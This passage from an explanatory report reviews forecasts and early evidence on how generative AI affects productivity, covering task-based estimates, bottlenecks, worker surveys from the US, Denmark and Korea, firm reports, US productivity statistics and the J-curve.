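The calculation also assumes that AI is used for every exposed task, because Merali argues that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. If AI is used for only 50 percent of those tasks, Aghion and Bunel's figure, the corrected forecasts fall to between 3.6 and 5.7 percent. With Acemoglu's 23 percent, they fall to between 1.7 and 2.6 percent. However, Merali's forecast is too low in one respect, because it uses the models of year five, and a gain over ten years should reflect those of year ten. With year-ten models and full adoption, the corrected figures would be about 9 and 16 percent if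 the trend continued for a decade.

There is some reason to doubt that better models would raise productivity if people keep working as they did in the experiment. On analytical and writing tasks, the best models scored 5 to 6 out of 7 by themselves, but people using them scored about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. The people apparently edited good answers into mediocre ones. On tasks that required several steps with other software, AI produced no clear gain in speed, though participants had only basic chatbots, and current agents would probably do better.

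### Estimates from conversations and from industries

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth over ten years, and 1.1 points to TFP growth. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The estimated saving averaged about 80 percent, far more than in the experiments. The researchers then weighted the savings by each occupation's wages and the time it spends on each task, and assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample.

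The estimate assumes that the whole economy will use AI within ten years for every task found in the sample, and that the models will not improve in the meantime. It also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. The researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own. But the test measured how well Claude predicts the length of a task, not how much time Claude saves.

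Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, reduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year to 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails, or to 1.0 for business customers who connect Claude to their own software. According to a footnote, they counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. So this estimate, too, depends heavily on how much of the economy's work counts as affected.

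Estimates from OECD economists fall between these and Acemoglu's. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or roughly 2.5 to 6 percent over ten years. They combined experimental results with measures of AI exposure and likely adoption, and used a model in which industries buy from one another. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, a bakery's costs fall even if the bakers never use AI. A 2025 update by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, covering slow, medium and fast adoption, put the gain in labor productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the large rich countries whose industries are most exposed to AI. These figures should be higher than the ones for TFP because labor productivity includes capital deepening.

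### New tasks and faster research

All of these estimates concern work that people already do. The larger forecasts mostly leave out new tasks, which is also Acemoglu's most important omission. Korinek and colleagues do include new tasks, but only as work for people whose old tasks AI has taken over. In their modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, similar to the US ratio from 1987 to 2017, and in their extreme scenario none appear. The new tasks are no more productive than the old ones, so they protect wages without raising TFP. They lower GDP slightly in the model because less work moves to capital. If AI lets people make things that nobody could make before, the model does not include that benefit.

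Research could matter more in the long run, because a faster flow of ideas would raise productivity growth itself, whereas cheaper tasks raise productivity only until everyone has adopted AI. Acemoglu set this channel aside as too slow to matter within ten years. AI has since produced major research results, especially in mathematics, which make its ability to do research much harder to doubt. They do less to weaken his point about timing, because a theorem adds nothing to GDP until someone finds a use for it. Aghion and Bunel also note that when AI suggests millions of new materials, people still have to test them in a laboratory.

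Korinek and colleagues likewise find only a small effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger than without AI. In their model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so when AI raises GDP by about a third, research spending also rises by about a third. This would enlarge the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but it would take decades.

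They rightly call this result a lower bound, because new ideas in the model do not improve AI itself, so AI cannot speed up its own development. The model can include such acceleration only through the assumed saving per task, and Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. The small figure for research therefore leaves out research that improves AI, the kind that could matter most before 2030. Several reviewers also thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

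### Tasks that do not improve

Skeptics reply that even if some tasks improve rapidly, the economy still depends on the others. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In the bakery, for example, answering every email instantly would not make the dough rise faster.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution between tasks*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, people can shift toward the tasks AI does well, and the gains grow. If it is below 1, the tasks that do not improve take up a growing share of people's time and money. For example, if AI did a fifth of all work instantly and for free, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the rise in output to 56 percent. If people needed all tasks in fixed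 proportions, the limit would be 25 percent.

Appel and colleagues applied this to the tasks within each occupation. With an elasticity of 0.5, their 1.8 points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, but in their substantial scenario it lowers the TFP gain only slightly, from 3.2 to 2.9 percent. The effects differ because bottlenecks matter most when AI speeds up some tasks enormously and others not at all. Claude's estimates imply that many tasks become at least five times faster, while the speedups in the substantial scenario are much smaller.

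Bottlenecks are therefore a weak argument for a forecast as low as 0.66 percent, since the elasticity hardly matters for gains that small. They are a stronger argument against the largest forecasts, but it is uncertain how strong, because the elasticity of 0.5 goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above it. A bottleneck can also disappear if AI or robots learn to do the task. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out, which is one reason they stop at 2030.

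Experts who agree about the technology also disagree about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4 percent, whereas the Korinek substantial scenario has growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 without any advances in robotics. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it concerned how soon such AI would arrive.

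## What firms and national statistics show so far

If a task takes up 20 percent of someone's working hours and AI cuts the time it takes by 40 percent, that person saves 8 percent of their hours. If two in five workers have such a task and use AI for it, the workforce as a whole saves 3.2 percent of its hours. Output rises only if people put the freed hours to use, and finding that rise in national statistics requires separating it from everything else that affects output. There is now some evidence on each of these steps.

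### How many hours workers save

The best American figures come from a quarterly online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. In the economists' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving rises from 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, put it at 2.1 percent in August 2026. By then 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but time spent using it made up only 5.3 percent of all work hours.

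The average user doesn't seem to save more time than before. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick and colleagues reported that users saved 5.4 percent of their hours. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI in the past week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, so a saving of 2.2 percent of all hours comes to about 5.5 percent per user. Nearly all the growth in total time saved therefore came from new users, even though the models had improved greatly. New users may have less use for AI than early ones, which would hold the average down. The survey's top answer is also only "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose agent did a week's work counts the same as one who saved five hours.

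These reports fit the experiments quite well. If people spend 5.3 of every hundred work hours using AI and save 2.1, the same work would have taken them 7.4 hours without it. That is a saving of 28 percent, close to the 27 percent Acemoglu assumed. But he calculated that AI would save only 1.2 percent of the country's labor after ten years, and workers already report saving 2.1 percent. With his labor share, that would raise TFP by about 1.1 percent, compared with his forecast of 0.66 percent.

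That comparison assumes that people estimate their time savings accurately and spend every saved hour producing something. Both assumptions are doubtful. Survey respondents have to guess how long last week's work would have taken without the tool, and the developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's guess. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they found no effect on earnings or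 hours, even among daily users, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

Chatbots could have raised productivity without changing pay or hours, if people got more done in the same time and their employers kept the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check output, because their financial data on firms stopped in 2022. An effect on pay could also have been too small to find. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported average time savings of 3 percent. If employers had passed on a third of that, pay would have risen by 1 percent, which the new version cannot rule out. The records also end in December 2024, when few people had AI agents.

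Most Danish workers who used chatbots (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. AI has also created new tasks, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. About 17 percent of users reported new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent where they did not. If a lawyer saves an hour on drafting and a colleague spends half an hour checking the draft, the firm gains only half an hour.

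### Time saved and output

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, directly examined whether time saved with AI turns into output. Both work at the Bank of Korea, which funded the study. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 through an online panel, weighting the answers to match the national workforce. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. They then estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

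People who had used AI in the past week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent when averaged across all workers. About half of the users saved little or nothing. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as *on-the-job leisure*, doing the same work and then taking it easier. Productivity statistics don't capture this gain because hours and output stay the same. It still has value to workers, and those who saved more time also reported a larger rise in job satisfaction.

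The correlation between time saved and output is weaker evidence than it looks. Some people use AI to write twice as many reports in the same week, while others write the usual number in less time. A mixture of the two would show no positive correlation, even though AI had made all of them more productive. The answers about output are also rather strange, since 36 percent of users said their output had fallen. Suh and Oh attribute this partly to inexperience with the tools, but many people may have found the question hard to answer.

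Leisure also explains only part of the gap. Among users, leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, probably less than half of the time they saved. Some of the rest went to other tasks, as in Denmark. Still, the study shows that each saved hour should not be counted as an hour's worth of extra output, which is how estimates based on time savings usually count it.

### What firms report

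Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Action Forum, summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which the figure was 69 percent. The two surveys covered different kinds of firms and may have defined use differently. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey with many small firms will find a lower rate of use.

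Even where firms have AI, many employees don't use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Forecasts that treat AI as fully adopted once a firm has bought it therefore overstate how much workers use it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia ran the four-country survey between November 2025 and January 2026. Most firms had seen no effect on productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives, who were more positive. They reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. However, the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. One explanation is that better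 products take time to bring in revenue. Another is that executives want to believe in the AI they have recently paid for.

Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Forecasts in Acemoglu's style count only cost savings, so they could be missing some of these gains. But a firm that wins customers with AI, like the bakery with faster replies, may be taking them from a competitor, in which case the economy gains much less than the firm does.

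Executives know whether their company has bought AI and how they plan to use it, but they can't easily tell what sales would have been without it, especially if the effect is small. If AI saves 2 percent of the hours at a firm with 50 employees, the total equals one full-time worker's hours. Spread across the staff, that is 48 minutes a week each, and an ordinary change in sales would hide it. So a firm that reports no effect may still have a small one. Reports of large gains also deserve some suspicion, because much of what executives say about AI is about the future. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*, an analysis of companies' calls with investors, about 95 percent of the sentences on productivity that mentioned AI referred to future gains.

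### American productivity since 2023

The latest official figures are good but not extraordinary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, labor productivity in American business outside farming grew 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the latest quarter alone. Quarterly rates vary too much to be evidence about AI's effect. For instance, the rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but fell to 1.8 percent within six months.

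| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 1.4% a year |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent and saw in it the first gains from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) initially showed 2.8 percent growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports a revision to 2.5 percent, with an average of 2.1 percent for the year. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives 3.0 percent for 2024, so by the annual averages, productivity growth slowed in 2025 as AI use was spreading.

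The timing is a bigger problem for his reading than the exact figure. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any firm could have reorganized around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (November 2026), Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and think the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so it misses the latest models. They still consider large and lasting productivity effects likely.

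The survey of hours gives a rough idea of how much AI could be contributing to labor productivity growth. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the reported time saving grew by about 0.8 percent of all hours, or 0.5 points a year. If every saved hour had become output, AI would have added about half a point a year to labor productivity growth, and if half of them had, a quarter of a point. An effect of that size could easily be in the data without being detectable. The estimate leaves out any gains in quality, as well as work that people would not have attempted without AI.

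Total factor productivity (TFP) is the better comparison for Acemoglu's forecast. The St. Louis Fed reports that it grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Such slow growth suggests that much of the recent rise in output per hour came from more equipment or harder use of it. AI may still have raised TFP while something else pulled it down.

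If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) found that output per worker in the information sector grew 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector was already growing fast before generative AI, and its growth has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest figure is about 6 points above average. If the sector makes up a twentieth of GDP, those 6 points add about 0.3 points to national growth. However, the extra growth may not come from people using AI in their work. The sector includes data centers, which produce a lot with very few employees, so output per worker rises when companies add servers.

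Comparisons across more industries are also inconclusive. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries whose workers saved one percentage point more of their time had 2.7 points faster productivity growth, relative to their pre-pandemic trend. The saved time can't explain all of that, since doing the same work in 1 percent fewer hours raises output per hour by only about 1 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from something else about those industries. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found that productivity had grown faster in sectors highly exposed to AI, but that the trends had been fairly steady over time. They would take a widening gap as early evidence of an AI effect.

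### Why building data centers is different

AI has raised investment spending. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, computers, data centers and power facilities contributed meaningfully to American GDP growth from 2025 through early 2026. But GDP counts a data center when companies build it, even if no one later uses it productively. If the baker pays a local builder $50,000 for a new oven, the town's GDP rises by $50,000 before she bakes any extra bread. The builder's work is real output, but it took labor and materials that could have gone into something else, so it is not a productivity gain from using the oven.

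Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so buying equipment from abroad doesn't raise it. The United States imports much of its computing equipment, and Soto and colleagues found that in some quarters imports offset much of the investment in AI. Reports that quote gross spending therefore overstate how much the AI boom has added to GDP.

The new equipment can raise labor productivity through capital deepening once people use it to produce more. TFP rises only if the extra output is worth more than the extra equipment costs. The building boom shows that investors expect this.

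### The J-curve and the precedent of computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did not accelerate until the mid-1990s. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the *productivity J-curve* to explain such delays. Firms have to spend time and money reorganizing before a new technology pays off, and the statistics miss much of what firms build in the meantime.

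Suppose the bakers, who make 1,600 loaves in 80 hours, spend 8 of those hours each week moving their orders and schedules to a new system. They now bake 1,440 loaves, so measured productivity falls from 20 loaves an hour to 18. They are also producing a better-organized bakery, but nobody counts it as output. Once they finish, they bake 1,760 loaves in the same 80 hours, and measured productivity rises to 22. The statistics understate their productivity at first and may overstate its growth later, when the bakery benefits from an investment that nobody recorded.

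Optimists use the J-curve to explain why large task-level gains haven't yet reached national figures. Humlum and Vestergaard think the Danish data look like the bottom of such a curve, because employers were investing in training and new procedures without any visible return. Acemoglu reasons that if the costs come first, the net gain within ten years should be smaller than his formula gives. The two views are compatible, since productivity on a J-curve can be low in the first decade and still end up very high.

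However, American productivity has grown faster than before the pandemic, whereas the J-curve theory predicts a period of weakness. Some other cause could be hiding the dip, but the same cause could also explain the good figures that optimists attribute to AI. Widespread but shallow use of AI also fits the theory poorly. A firm where a few people ask a chatbot for help with emails is probably not making a large hidden investment, so there is little reason to expect a large return.

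There would be good reason to doubt the J-curve if firms that reorganized thoroughly around AI in 2024 and 2025 were still no more productive than similar firms several years later, or if the productivity gap between exposed and unexposed industries failed to widen as use deepened. Supporters of the J-curve need to set a deadline, because without one they can count any number of flat years as the bottom of the curve. Productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s, roughly fifteen years after the first IBM PC came out in 1981. The GenAI Adoption Tracker shows generative AI reaching a similar share of workers in a third of the time, and if the productivity gains also came three times as fast, they would arrive around the end of 2027. But reorganizing a company may take as long as it did in the 1980s, and the gains might then not arrive until well into the 2030s.
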